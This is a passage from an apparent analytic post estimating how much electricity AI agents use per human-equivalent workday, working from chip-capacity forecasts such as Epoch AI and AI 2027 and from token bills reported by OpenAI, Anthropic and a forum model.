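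Figures in the post's other footnotes suggest that counting only output tokens can understate an agent's electricity use. On RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, an agent used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens in an eight-hour run. The run cost about $123, while METR paid each human expert about $1,855. The agent's output alone would fall below Epoch AI's range for a workday on software tasks. But at caseymilkweed's $12 per H100-hour, $123 is about ten H100-hours, or 10 kWh (our arithmetic). Storing text the model had already read, to avoid processing it again, would have made the run cheaper.

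The second calculation, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, estimates that the whole world could run 6.8 million workers in early 2026, almost the same number as Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone. It starts with about 6 million H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, and assigns 60% of them to inference. Allowing for spare capacity, a server with eight of these chips produces 1,500 tokens a second, enough for 15 "digital employees" that each write 100 tokens a second.

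At that speed, an employee writes 2.9 million tokens in eight hours, close to the 2.7 million behind Epoch AI's median. 01.me's estimate uses 7.5 times as many chips as Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, but each chip in Epoch AI's estimate produces about 2.4 times as many tokens. 01.me also counts each place on a server as one person working 40 hours a week, whereas Epoch AI assumes the chips run for three shifts a day. These two differences offset the larger number of chips.

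01.me makes a separate estimate of power, at about 650 watts per employee including cooling, which comes to 5.2 kWh per workday (our arithmetic).

| Count | Chips per worker while working | kWh per workday | Load of a million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, median | 0.2 H100e | 1.6 | about 70 MW |
| caseymilkweed | 0.5 H100 | 4 | 167 MW |
| 01.me | 0.53 H200 | 5.2 | 217 MW |

01.me also claims that an agent writing code or documents does 10 to 100 times as much work as a person without AI. If so, a person's workday of output would take 0.05 to 0.5 kWh, but the calculation includes no measurement to support the claim.

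An older forecast for 2030 shows how much of Epoch AI's wide interval comes from uncertainty about the amount of human work a token represents. *What will GPT2030 look like?* converts tokens to human work using the number of words processed per minute, and estimates that the company that trains such a model could use it to do 1.8 million years of human work. The range is 0.4 to 10 million years, a factor of 25.

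### Epoch AI's later work

Epoch AI has since rebuilt both halves of the calculation, but for the world's chips rather than OpenAI's. In May 2026 it replaced the assumed utilisation with a model of how a server spends its time, which counts either the time spent on arithmetic or the time spent moving data, whichever is longer. Moving data takes longer when a language model writes its output, but a server can load the parameters once for hundreds of users, and with enough users arithmetic becomes the limit again.

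Epoch AI fitted this model to 111 benchmark runs and found that real servers reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. It then calculated how many output tokens per second the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce with Kimi K2.6, an open model. We assume each chip draws 1.7 kW, Dean's figure for a B200, which gives a total of 5.8 GW.

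| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens a second | kWh per million output tokens | kWh for a workday of 0.8 to 8 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.6 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 0.27 | 0.2 to 2.1 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 3.2 | 2.6 to 26 |

The electricity per output token varies by a factor of 40 with the length of the input, and the October 2025 count had no separate term for input length. According to Epoch AI's sources, the average request from a coding agent is about 25,000 tokens, so the middle row is the best match for agents. Its figure is a little under half of what we calculated for the METR tasks on OpenAI's fleet. However, Kimi K2.6 has only 32 billion active parameters, fewer than Epoch AI's lowest guess for GPT-5. The table probably overstates the electricity needed for the longest inputs, because Epoch AI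 treats each request as a single exchange, and an agent can reuse text that the server has already processed.

This also affects the H100e as a unit. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity for running agents grew almost twice as fast as its 8-bit computing, which grew 2.6-fold. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the analysis, a GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of an H200 on Epoch AI's index. But when Epoch AI checked the index against the model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered only about half the predicted throughput. Repeating the 2025 calculation with 2026 chips, counted by 8-bit speed, would probably underestimate the number of workers and overestimate the electricity each one needs.

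The newest count, Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), starts with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027 instead of tokens, since memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. It converts the shipments into GB300s and multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a full-time job, so these agents would match the working hours of 140 to 700 million employees. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model that is cheaper to run, the same chips could support 1.9 billion agents. No single company would have all of these agents, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025.

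We can roughly estimate these agents' electricity use from a benchmark that Nvidia published. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. At 1.7 kW per chip, each agent draws 30 watts and uses about 0.24 kWh per agent-workday. If Li and Bye fit about as many DeepSeek agents on a chip, their frontier agents each need 11 to 58 times as much hardware, so they use about 3 to 14 kWh per agent-workday (our arithmetic). This is several times Epoch AI's 1.6 kWh, but the two figures measure different things. Li and Bye count hours and say that agents can work much faster than people, with varying quality, so an agent-workday on a 2026 model could produce several human workdays of output or none.

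## The AI 2027 forecast: hundreds of thousands of fast copies on 6% of a company's chips

Denain and colleagues left open how fast each of their workers would run. Dean forecast both the number of copies and their speed as part of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025. It describes a fictional company whose AI systems take over its research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year for this, though their median dates were somewhat later. Dean assumes that the company uses 6% of its chips to run the AI researchers, because running more copies would leave too few chips for their experiments.

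### Why memory sets the pace

Memory speed limits inference because the chip fetches the parameters and each copy's store of intermediate results (its *KV cache*) again for every token. Copies that run in step, as a *batch*, share one fetch of the parameters, but each needs its own cache. On average:

**Data read per token = size of the parameters ÷ copies in the batch + size of one copy's cache**

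A chip's memory bandwidth divided by this amount gives the most tokens it can write in a second.

### The worked example

Dean's example uses an inference chip that he expected the leading company to design in-house for 2027. It would have as much silicon as 60 H100s, the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s, 17.8 terabytes (TB) of memory and a bandwidth of 720 TB a second. He put its cost at $600,000, most of it for memory.

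The model's 10 trillion parameters take up 5 TB at 4 bits (half a byte) each. Dean sets aside another 1.8 TB for miscellaneous uses, which leaves 11 TB for caches. He assumes that each copy keeps a history of 20,000 tokens. For each token, each of the model's 250 layers stores two lists of 50,000 numbers, at half a byte per number. A common design that shares these lists between parts of the model cuts the total to a tenth, or 25 gigabytes (GB) per copy. The chip therefore has room for 440 copies.

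The chip reads all 16 TB of parameters and caches to write one token for each of the 440 copies. It can read 720 TB a second, so each copy writes 45 tokens a second. A thousand such chips would run 440,000 copies.

At the other extreme, Dean spreads one instance of the model over ten chips and has it serve only ten copies. Each step reads 5.3 TB, made up of the 5 TB of parameters and ten small caches, and the ten chips' memories together supply 7,200 TB a second. Each copy therefore writes about 1,350 tokens a second, but a thousand chips run only 1,000 copies. This assumes that the chips lose no time passing data to each other. Spreading the model over more chips would eventually stop helping, because the chips would spend their time waiting for data from each other.

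The fast copies are 30 times as fast as the slow ones, but there are only 1/440 as many, so the same chips produce about a fifteenth as many tokens. In the batch of 440, each token's share of the parameters is about 11 GB, on top of 25 GB for the cache, compared with a share of 500 GB in the batch of ten.

Most of the speed is possible with a much smaller loss of output. If four chips share one instance and serve 300 copies, each step reads 12.5 TB at 2,880 TB a second, and each copy writes 230 tokens a second. We chose this arrangement because it gives exactly the speed Dean forecasts for the first quarter of 2027. Its copies are five times as fast as those in the batch of 440, and the chips write only 13% fewer tokens.

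| On 1,000 projected chips | Many slow copies | In between (our arrangement) | Few fast copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per instance | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Copies per instance | 440 | 300 | 10 |
| Tokens a second per copy | 45 | 230 | 1,350 |
| Total copies | 440,000 | 75,000 | 1,000 |
| Total tokens a second | 19.8 million | 17.3 million | 1.35 million |
| kWh per million tokens (our arithmetic) | 0.77 | 0.89 | 11 |

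The last row uses 0.55 kW per H100e, Dean's all-in figure for chips made in 2027, or 55 kW for each projected chip.

Memory built into the processor would ease the trade-off because it is much faster. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes chips from Groq and Cerebras that use it. Dean lists a Cerebras chip with a memory bandwidth of 21,000 TB a second, almost 30 times that of his projected chip. But it holds only 44 GB, so the 10-trillion-parameter model would need about 114 of them just to store its weights, before any cache. At Dean's price of $2 million to $3 million each, one instance would cost at least $230 million (our arithmetic).

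### The copies through 2027

Dean assumed, without much evidence, that a company would value more copies and faster copies about equally, and he did not expect it to choose either extreme. The table uses his figures for copies, speeds and chips, and we calculated the power.

| Quarter of 2027 | Chips for researchers (H100e) | Copies | Tokens a second per copy | Model size (parameters) | Total power | Power per copy |
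|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400,000 | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion | 220 MW | 0.73 kW |
| Second | 600,000 | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion | 330 MW | 0.83 kW |
| Third | 800,000 | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion | 440 MW | 0.88 kW |
| Fourth | 1 million | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion | 550 MW | 0.92 kW |

In his summary, however, Dean gives about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. At his figure of 10 words a second for human thought, each copy would write 500 words, or about 670 tokens, a second. Together, the million copies would write 2.6 times as many tokens as the 600,000 copies in the table, on the same 6% of the company's chips. Each copy would use 0.55 kW instead of 0.92 kW.

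The summary's figure doesn't fit the worked example either. Each chip would have to write 67,000 tokens a second. At that rate, it would have enough bandwidth to read only about 11 GB per token, but one copy's cache alone is 25 GB. A smaller model would probably have smaller caches, which might resolve the mismatch. We use the table because we can reproduce its first row from the worked example.

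### From copies to workdays

In the first quarter, a copy that runs for eight hours uses 5.9 kWh and writes 6.6 million tokens. The electricity needed for one human workday of output depends on how many workdays of output those tokens represent.

One answer is to account for the copy's speed. Dean estimates that it averages around 20 times human thinking speed. If humans think at ten words a second, that is about 13 tokens a second, a figure that *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also uses. A copy running at 230 tokens a second would then be closer to 17 times human speed, but we keep Dean's 20. The copy therefore does 20 workdays of work in eight hours, using about 0.3 kWh per workday, and a million workers need an average of 12 MW.

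The other method assumes that the copy uses as many tokens per workday as GPT-5 used on METR's software tasks, which is 0.8 to 8 million. The copy's 6.6 million tokens then cover between 0.8 and 8 workdays, at 0.7 to 7 kWh per workday. A million workers would need between 30 and 300 MW.

| How we credit a first-quarter copy | Tokens per workday | Workdays done in eight hours | kWh per workday |
|---|---|---|---|
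| 20 times human thinking speed | 330,000 | 20 | 0.3 |
| Software tasks, fewest tokens | 800,000 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Software tasks, most tokens | 8 million | 0.8 | 7 |

The three rows differ by a factor of 24, although the chips, model and electricity are the same in each. In the first row, each model token counts as much as a token of human thought, while the task figures include every token GPT-5 needed to finish a task, even any it used on mistakes.

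The true figure could lie outside the range in the table. Dean's copies in early 2027 are supposed to be better programmers than any person, so they may need fewer tokens than GPT-5 did. But research is less tidy than METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario with OpenAI's data on its own work, where the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario implies. Messier work usually leads to more failed attempts, and so uses more electricity per finished workday.

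We use only the first quarter for this conversion. By the fourth quarter, the scenario's AI systems are far beyond any human researcher, so their output is hard to express in human workdays.

### How the projected chip compares with real ones

The projected chip is closer in size to a whole rack of the chips now on sale than to a single one. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks hold 72 chips each. Epoch AI lists both racks at 576 TB a second of bandwidth, with 13.4 TB of memory in the GB200 rack and 20.7 TB in the GB300 rack. A company could get the bandwidth of Dean's 4,000 first-quarter chips from 5,000 of these racks.

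The racks use much more electricity, though. At 1.7 kW per chip, Dean's figure for a B200, a rack draws 122 kW, and 5,000 of them draw 612 MW instead of 220 MW. Each copy would then take about 2 kW. Dean's chip gets 2.8 times as much bandwidth per kilowatt as these racks. Some of this advantage may come from our conversion, which uses his average of 0.55 kW per H100e for all chips made in 2027. The inference chip has twice as much bandwidth per H100e as an H100, and faster memory draws more power, so it may draw more than that average.

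A real counterpart of the chip appeared earlier than Dean expected. In June 2026, OpenAI and Broadcom (2026) announced Jalapeño, the first chip OpenAI has designed for running language models. They said it went from design to production in nine months with help from OpenAI's own models, and that deployment at gigawatt scale would begin in 2026. Dean had predicted that AI systems would help design such chips. But Jalapeño is much smaller than the device in his forecast. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026) describes it as a single chip, about as large as manufacturers can print in one piece.

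According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*, OpenAI claims its Jalapeño chip has up to 1.9 times the throughput per kilowatt of Nvidia's best chip, and 3.6 times lower latency (the delay before a user gets a response). If the racks achieved the full 1.9-fold gain, the first-quarter copies would need about 320 MW, or 1.1 kW each. However, OpenAI is describing its own product, and "up to" probably refers to the workload that suits the chip best.

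Dean also assumes that the memory runs at its full rated speed, but the servers in Epoch AI's benchmark runs reached only about 30% of it. The next table shows our calculation of the electricity needed to produce the first quarter's output on each kind of hardware.

| Hardware | Power per copy at 230 tokens a second | kWh per workday, at 20 times thinking speed | kWh per workday, software tasks |
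|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's projected chip | 0.73 kW | 0.3 | 0.7 to 7 |
| Jalapeño, at 1.9 times the racks' throughput per kilowatt | 1.1 kW | 0.4 | 1 to 10 |
| Nvidia racks at full memory speed | 2.0 kW | 0.8 | 2 to 20 |
| Nvidia racks at 30% of full memory speed | 6.8 kW | 2.7 | 7 to 66 |

The projected chip would also be short of computing power. A 10-trillion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10¹³ operations per token, so the 17,250 tokens a second that Dean forecasts for each chip in the first quarter would take 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The chip's peak is about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and perhaps twice that with 4-bit numbers, so it would have to run at almost 90% of its 4-bit peak. The servers in Epoch AI's benchmark runs reached 65% of their peak. At 65%, the chip would write about a quarter fewer tokens than forecast, even if memory never slowed it down.

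Dean's specifications also contain an error: he gives the chip 17.8 TB of memory, but the 360 stacks of 24 GB he specifies would hold 8.6 TB. His bandwidth figure is correct for 360 stacks at 2 TB a second each. With 8.6 TB, one chip would have room for the caches of about 73 copies instead of 440. The correction doesn't undermine the first-quarter forecast, because four chips would still have enough memory for the parameters and 300 caches.

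### How the projected model compares with real ones

Dean based the model's size on a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a thousand times the computation that trained GPT-4. Like Aschenbrenner, he used the square-root rule for model size, which gives about 32-fold growth here. He started from an estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4. By our arithmetic, that gives 6.3 trillion parameters, which he rounded up generously to 10 trillion.

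The models of 2025 and 2026 whose size outsiders have estimated are much smaller than Dean's. Epoch AI put GPT-5 at 50 to 300 billion active parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters, the active ones, for each token. Dean instead counts "dense-equivalent" parameters, the size of a model that uses all of its parameters for each token and costs as much to run. In his example, 2.5 trillion active parameters are equivalent to 10 trillion. At that ratio, GPT-5 would have 0.2 to 1.2 trillion dense-equivalent parameters, which makes Dean's model 8 to 50 times as large.

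Shrinking the model cuts electricity use by a smaller proportion than it cuts the model's size, because the chip also has to read the caches. In the arrangement with 300 copies, the chip reads 42 GB per token, of which 17 GB is parameters and the rest is cache. Shrinking the model tenfold without changing the caches would save only about a third of the electricity (our arithmetic). This also limits the effect of Dean's boldest assumption about models, that better algorithms will cut the size of the best one from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion within a year while making it far more capable. In his table, each chip writes only 50% more tokens after the fivefold reduction. He seems to have kept the caches the same size. If they shrank along with the model, the fourth-quarter copies would use less electricity than we have calculated.

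The length of a copy's history probably matters more. At 230 tokens a second, a copy writes 20,000 tokens in under 90 seconds, so it would have to keep summarising its own work to stay within the history that Dean allows. The average request from a coding agent in 2026 is a little longer, at about 25,000 tokens, and Epoch AI also models requests of 128,000. At 128,000 tokens, each cache would grow to 160 GB, each of the 300 copies would slow from 230 tokens a second to 54, and each token would take more than four times as much electricity (our arithmetic). Better cache compression would offset some of this.

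### How the forecast of computing power has held up

In early 2026, AI Futures Project compared its scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the measurable predictions ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training runs. The group's best guess, which it stressed was uncertain, was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Dean had forecast a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026 and one five times as large by March 2027. If training runs are no longer growing as fast as Dean forecast, a 10-trillion-parameter model in early 2027 is less likely, but the chips to run copies would still be available.

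Estimates of OpenAI's fleet support the grade for computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts it at 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The midpoint is about a million, which is what Dean forecast as the leading company's average for 2025. To match his forecast average of 4 million for 2026 with steady growth, OpenAI's fleet would have to end the year at about 6.3 million, almost four times its size at the start (our arithmetic). Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts growth in the world's stock of AI chips at about 3.3 times a year since 2022, whereas Dean expected 2.25 times a year through 2027.

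Dean's power figures have been less accurate. OpenAI reported 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which is 1.1 kW for each of its 1.7 million H100e. Dean's world totals for that date work out to 0.83 kW per H100e, about a quarter less (our arithmetic). If his 2027 figure is too low by the same proportion, each first-quarter copy on his projected chip would draw 1 kW instead of 0.73 kW.

The forecasters have since changed their timelines more than once. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Dean, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's speedup of AI research was about five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect an AI system that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The date affects the electricity estimate because it determines which chips the AI researchers would run on. In 2027 these would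 mostly be Nvidia racks, along with early chips like Jalapeño, so 1 to 2 kW is a better guess than Dean's 0.7 to 0.9 kW for a copy running at 230 tokens a second. The figure could be several times higher if memory runs as far below its rated speed as it does in current servers.

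## Estimates from token bills: a 2026 forum model and the labs' own agents

Dean had to guess which chips the AI researchers of 2027 would run on. By 2026, companies were paying for a good deal of AI research work by the token, so we can also estimate its electricity use from the bills. If we know what share of each dollar goes to power, we can convert a bill to kilowatt-hours without knowing the chip, the model or how busy the servers are.

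In a May 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, an engineer with a background in energy noted that AI companies were signing power deals that looked out of proportion to published estimates of how much electricity training uses. The engineer suspected that running the models would use more electricity than training them, so the post starts with an amount of human work and estimates the electricity AI systems would need to do it.

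### From a bill to kilowatt-hours

The forum model multiplies four numbers and divides by a fifth:

**kWh per workday = tokens per workday × price per token × running costs as a share of price × electricity as a share of running costs ÷ price of a kilowatt-hour**

| Input | Central value | Result so far (our arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per workday | 12 million | |
| Price | $1.40 per million tokens | $16.80 |
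| Running costs as a share of price | 60% | $10.08 |
| Electricity as a share of running costs | 12% | $1.21 |
| Price of electricity | $0.06 per kWh | 20 kWh |

At 20 kWh per workday, a million workers would need an average of about 0.84 GW. The author focused mainly on about a billion workers, who would use around 5,000 billion kWh a year, or some 15% of the world's current electricity use. That equals 20 kWh per worker for 250 workdays a year (our arithmetic).

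The last three inputs don't depend on the kind of work, so we can combine them into one conversion rate. Sixty per cent of 12% of a dollar is 7.2 cents, which buys 1.2 kWh at 6 cents per kWh. We can use this *forum rate* of 1.2 kWh per dollar to convert any token bill to electricity.

The shares come from company accounts and press reports. In the first half of 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $4.3 billion and spent $2.5 billion, or 58% of it, on delivering its services. Anthropic's gross margin of about 40% implies a share of about 60%. The electricity share is based mainly on the reported costs of a 1 GW data centre, and the 6 cents is based on industrial prices in Texas.

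The original gives each input a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program draws a value from every range, calculates the answer and repeats this hundreds of times. The formula for tokens gives half a million to 70 million per workday. With the other inputs at their central values, the result ranges from under 1 kWh to almost 120 kWh. The central values in the table are averages of lopsided ranges, so they are higher than the typical draw. The median draw is closer to 9 million tokens and $0.90 per million, and multiplying the medians gives about 10 kWh, half the central figure (our arithmetic).

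### How the token count fell

The first version of the post assumed about 140 million tokens per workday at about $5 per million, which comes to $700. At the forum rate, that workday would have used 840 kWh, and a million workers would have needed 35 GW (our arithmetic).

A reader then pointed the author to figures from SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm that had used Claude Opus 4.7 for analysts' work such as turning spreadsheets into dashboards, building financial models and reviewing company earnings. Eight hours of this work cost roughly $7 to $30 in tokens. The average price was about $1 per million tokens, so a workday used roughly 7 to 30 million tokens. The price was well below the list price for output because an agent re-reads its history at every step and the provider charges much less for text it has stored. The author cut the estimate to about 10 million tokens and $1,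 and the tails of the ranges raise the averages to the 12 million tokens and $1.40 in the table.

Paid work is better evidence here than a benchmark, since a firm that pays for its own tokens has a reason not to waste them. But the reader estimated the $7 to $30 by eye from a few examples, and they were analysts' tasks, which are easier than research to break into steps and check. The author kept the upper end of the range high for this reason, and because of METR's benchmark results. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, seemed to need an allowance of tens of millions of tokens to manage tasks that take people a few hours.

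The author also doubts that eight one-hour tasks use as many tokens as one eight-hour task. A longer task needs more planning, checking and recovery from mistakes, and the agent carries a longer history throughout. The same doubt applies to the range of 0.8 to 8 million tokens for software tasks, which we scaled up from one-hour tasks.

### Fewer kilowatt-hours for each dollar

The forum rate of 1.2 kWh per dollar is too high because two of the model's inputs assume different electricity prices. The 12% share of cost comes from a data centre that costs $35 billion to build and spends $1.3 billion a year on electricity. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 billion kWh, so this data centre pays at least 15 cents per kWh. The model divides the 12% share by a price of 6 cents, which overstates the electricity about 2.5 times.

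We can avoid the mismatch by working from the data centre's total cost. If the building and its chips last three to five years, as the author assumes, the site costs $8 billion to $13 billion a year, including electricity. Each dollar of running costs then corresponds to 0.7 to 1.1 kWh. About 60 cents of each dollar spent on tokens covers running costs, so a dollar of tokens corresponds to 0.4 to 0.6 kWh. We use 0.5 kWh per dollar as the *corrected rate*. This lowers the forum model's estimate for a workday from 20 kWh to about 8 kWh, and the load of a million workers to 350 MW.

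Even this is probably too high for bills at list prices. The 60% is an average over a whole company, including subscribers who pay a flat fee and may use more than they pay for. Developers who pay list price for each token probably leave the company a bigger margin. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has claimed that its models cost $87,000 a day to run and would bring in $562,000 a day at list prices. At that ratio, 15.5%, a dollar of tokens corresponds to about 0.13 kWh. The author allows that the estimate could also be too low, since a company may sell tokens below cost to win customers.

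Estimates that start from chips give much less electricity per token than estimates from token bills. Our calculation from Epoch AI's server model came to 0.27 kWh per million output tokens, for requests with 25 input tokens per output token. Token bills also count input, and dividing by all the tokens gives about 0.01 kWh per million. At a price of $1.40 per million tokens, the corrected rate gives 0.7 kWh per million, almost 70 times as much. The gap arises partly because our calculation used a small model, Kimi K2.6, and partly because Epoch AI assumes that servers always run at benchmark speed. If a leading model used ten times the electricity per token, 12 million tokens would need 1.2 kWh, close to the 1.6 kWh we derived from Epoch AI's median for OpenAI. The bill for the same tokens gives 8 to 20 kWh. The answer probably lies between the two methods' estimates, because servers are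 partly idle in practice and prices include profit.

### OpenAI's bills

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed how much their own staff use agents, but in dollars and agent-hours, so all conversions to electricity from here on are ours.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. The 90th-percentile user in the research organisation used more than $7,000 a day. The company counts everyone in that organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

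At the forum rate, $600 a day is 720 kWh, a steady draw of 30 kW. At the corrected rate it is 300 kWh, or 12.5 kW. The 90th-percentile bill comes to between 3,500 and 8,400 kWh a day. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, OpenAI's chart shows that the median bill was close to zero through February, about $150 in June and into July, and about $600 by late August. He guesses that the fourfold jump came when staff gained access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. If he is right, some of the jump may be due to a higher price per token, and electricity use would have risen by less than the bill.

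OpenAI also reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human workday, including the time of subagents that a researcher's agents start.

Dividing $600 by 3.1 does not give the cost of an agent-workday, even though the result, $194, is close to the $180 from Anthropic's 800-hour project. The $600 is the median user's bill, while the 3.1 is a total for the whole organisation and includes the agents of its heaviest users. The calculation needs the average bill, which OpenAI has not published.

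The top tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 each a day, which adds at least $700 to the average daily bill. The next four-tenths use at least $600 each, which adds at least $240. The average bill is therefore at least $940 a day, even if the lower half use nothing, and an agent-workday costs at least $303. The $303 estimate holds only if the spending and agent-workday figures cover the same people, days and tools. They may not, because OpenAI says that its metrics cover most but not all usage.

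The average is probably well above the floor, because spending often follows a lognormal curve, in which a few people spend many times the median. A lognormal curve through OpenAI's two figures has an average of about $3,800 a day, or $1,200 per agent-workday. A thousand researchers would draw 20 MW around the clock at the floor and the corrected rate, or 190 MW at the lognormal average and the forum rate. OpenAI had 1.9 GW in total at the end of 2025.

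### Anthropic's 800-hour project

Anthropic has published the cost of a complete research project. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to work on an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. They chose it partly because a computer can score the result. The score is the percentage a method recovers of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong student trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23%. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran their own experiments and shared results on a forum. They recovered 97% in five days.

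The agents ran for 800 hours in total, and the project cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. An eight-hour agent-workday cost $180, which at the forum rate is 216 kWh, or 27 kW for each agent while it runs. A million agent-workdays every day would need 9 GW. A million agents running all the time would do three million agent-workdays a day and need 27 GW.

These figures are too high for running the agents alone, because the bill includes their experiments. Wen and colleagues describe the $18,000 as the cost of compute and API calls, and Anthropic says it covered tokens and model training, but neither gives the split. The experiments trained small models of up to 4 billion parameters, and each training run took less than two hours. At $3 an hour, the H100 price implied by Aschenbrenner's figure for the A100, running one H100 for every agent-hour would have cost $2,400, or 13% of the bill.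 But some of the winning methods trained the same model 16 times with different random seeds and combined the results, so the agents may have used several chips each.

The rental price also sets a rough upper limit on the electricity. At $3 an hour each, $22.50 an hour pays for seven and a half H100s, whether they produce tokens or train models. At 1 kW each, they draw 7.5 kW, a little over a quarter of the 27 kW from the forum rate. A million agent-workdays a day would then need 2.5 GW. The load would be lower if part of the $22.50 was the seller's profit on the tokens, and higher if the chips were cheaper.

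In a later project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that reduce faults such as deception or flattery in small models. They report inference cost separately, at about $4 an hour per agent, compared with the $150 an hour they pay human researchers. At the forum rate, $4 an hour corresponds to a draw of 4.8 kW, or 38 kWh per agent-workday. At the corrected rate, it corresponds to 2 kW, or 16 kWh.

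The older project cost nearly six times as much per hour, and training can explain only part of the gap. Chen and colleagues start every attempt in a fresh session and have the agent keep its notes in a file, so they don't pay for it to re-read a history that grows all day. The agent probably also sits idle while its latest method trains for half an hour on an H200. The charts show 1,660 proposed methods across ten faults, and five agents worked on each fault for at most 48 hours. Each agent therefore proposed at least 0.7 methods an hour. If it trained them all, the H200s would add roughly 0.35 kW per agent, which is small compared with the power used for inference because the trained models were so small.

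| What the bill covers | Cost | kWh at the corrected rate | kWh at the forum rate | Load of a million a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum model, one human workday | $16.80 | 8 | 20 | 0.35 to 0.84 GW |
| Analysts' tasks, one human workday | $7 to $30 | 3.5 to 15 | 8 to 36 | 0.15 to 1.5 GW |
| Chen and colleagues, one agent-workday, inference only | $32 | 16 | 38 | 0.7 to 1.6 GW |
| Wen and colleagues, one agent-workday with experiments | $180 | 90 | 216 | 3.8 to 9 GW |
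| OpenAI, one agent-workday, lowest possible average | $303 | 152 | 364 | 6.3 to 15 GW |

OpenAI's agents look the most expensive by a wide margin, though we do not know why. Its researchers may favour the largest models and the fastest settings, since they don't pay the bill, and their agents may work from longer histories. All the dollar figures in the table use prices for outside customers, though Wen and colleagues' bill also includes some training.

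### Thirty thousand agents at once

In September 2026, Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would track how much of its research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August.

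If each of them drew the 27 kW we derived from the 800-hour project, together they would need 810 MW. We can compare that only roughly with the size of Anthropic's whole fleet. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%. That leaves about 10% to 15% for Anthropic and xAI. The world's chips needed something over 10 GW, so these two had 1 to 1.5 GW between them. If Anthropic had half of this and its fleet grew as fast as the world's stock of chips, by a factor of 3.3 a year, it had 1.1 to 1.7 GW by August.

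On these numbers, the agents would have used between half and three-quarters of Anthropic's computing capacity. That is hard to believe, because the company was also serving paying customers and training new models. Its fleet was probably larger than our estimate, since Epoch AI expected the leading laboratories to add computing faster than the rest of the world in 2026, but 810 MW would be reasonable only if the fleet were several times larger.

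The later project's $4 an hour fits much better. It implies 60 MW for the 30,000 agents at the corrected rate and 144 MW at the forum rate, which is 4% to 13% of our estimate of the fleet. Dean assumed 6% for the leading company of late 2027.

The lower figure also implies a more plausible number of tokens per decision. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than 1 billion decisions by its agents in August. If these all came from the 30,000 agents, each made about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. At a blended $1 per million tokens, $4 an hour pays for about 90,000 tokens per decision. Epoch AI's average for a coding agent's request is about 25,000 tokens, so a 90,000-token history would be long but not unusual. The older project's $22.50 an hour would pay for 500,000 tokens per decision, far more than an agent normally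 needs to re-read before each step.

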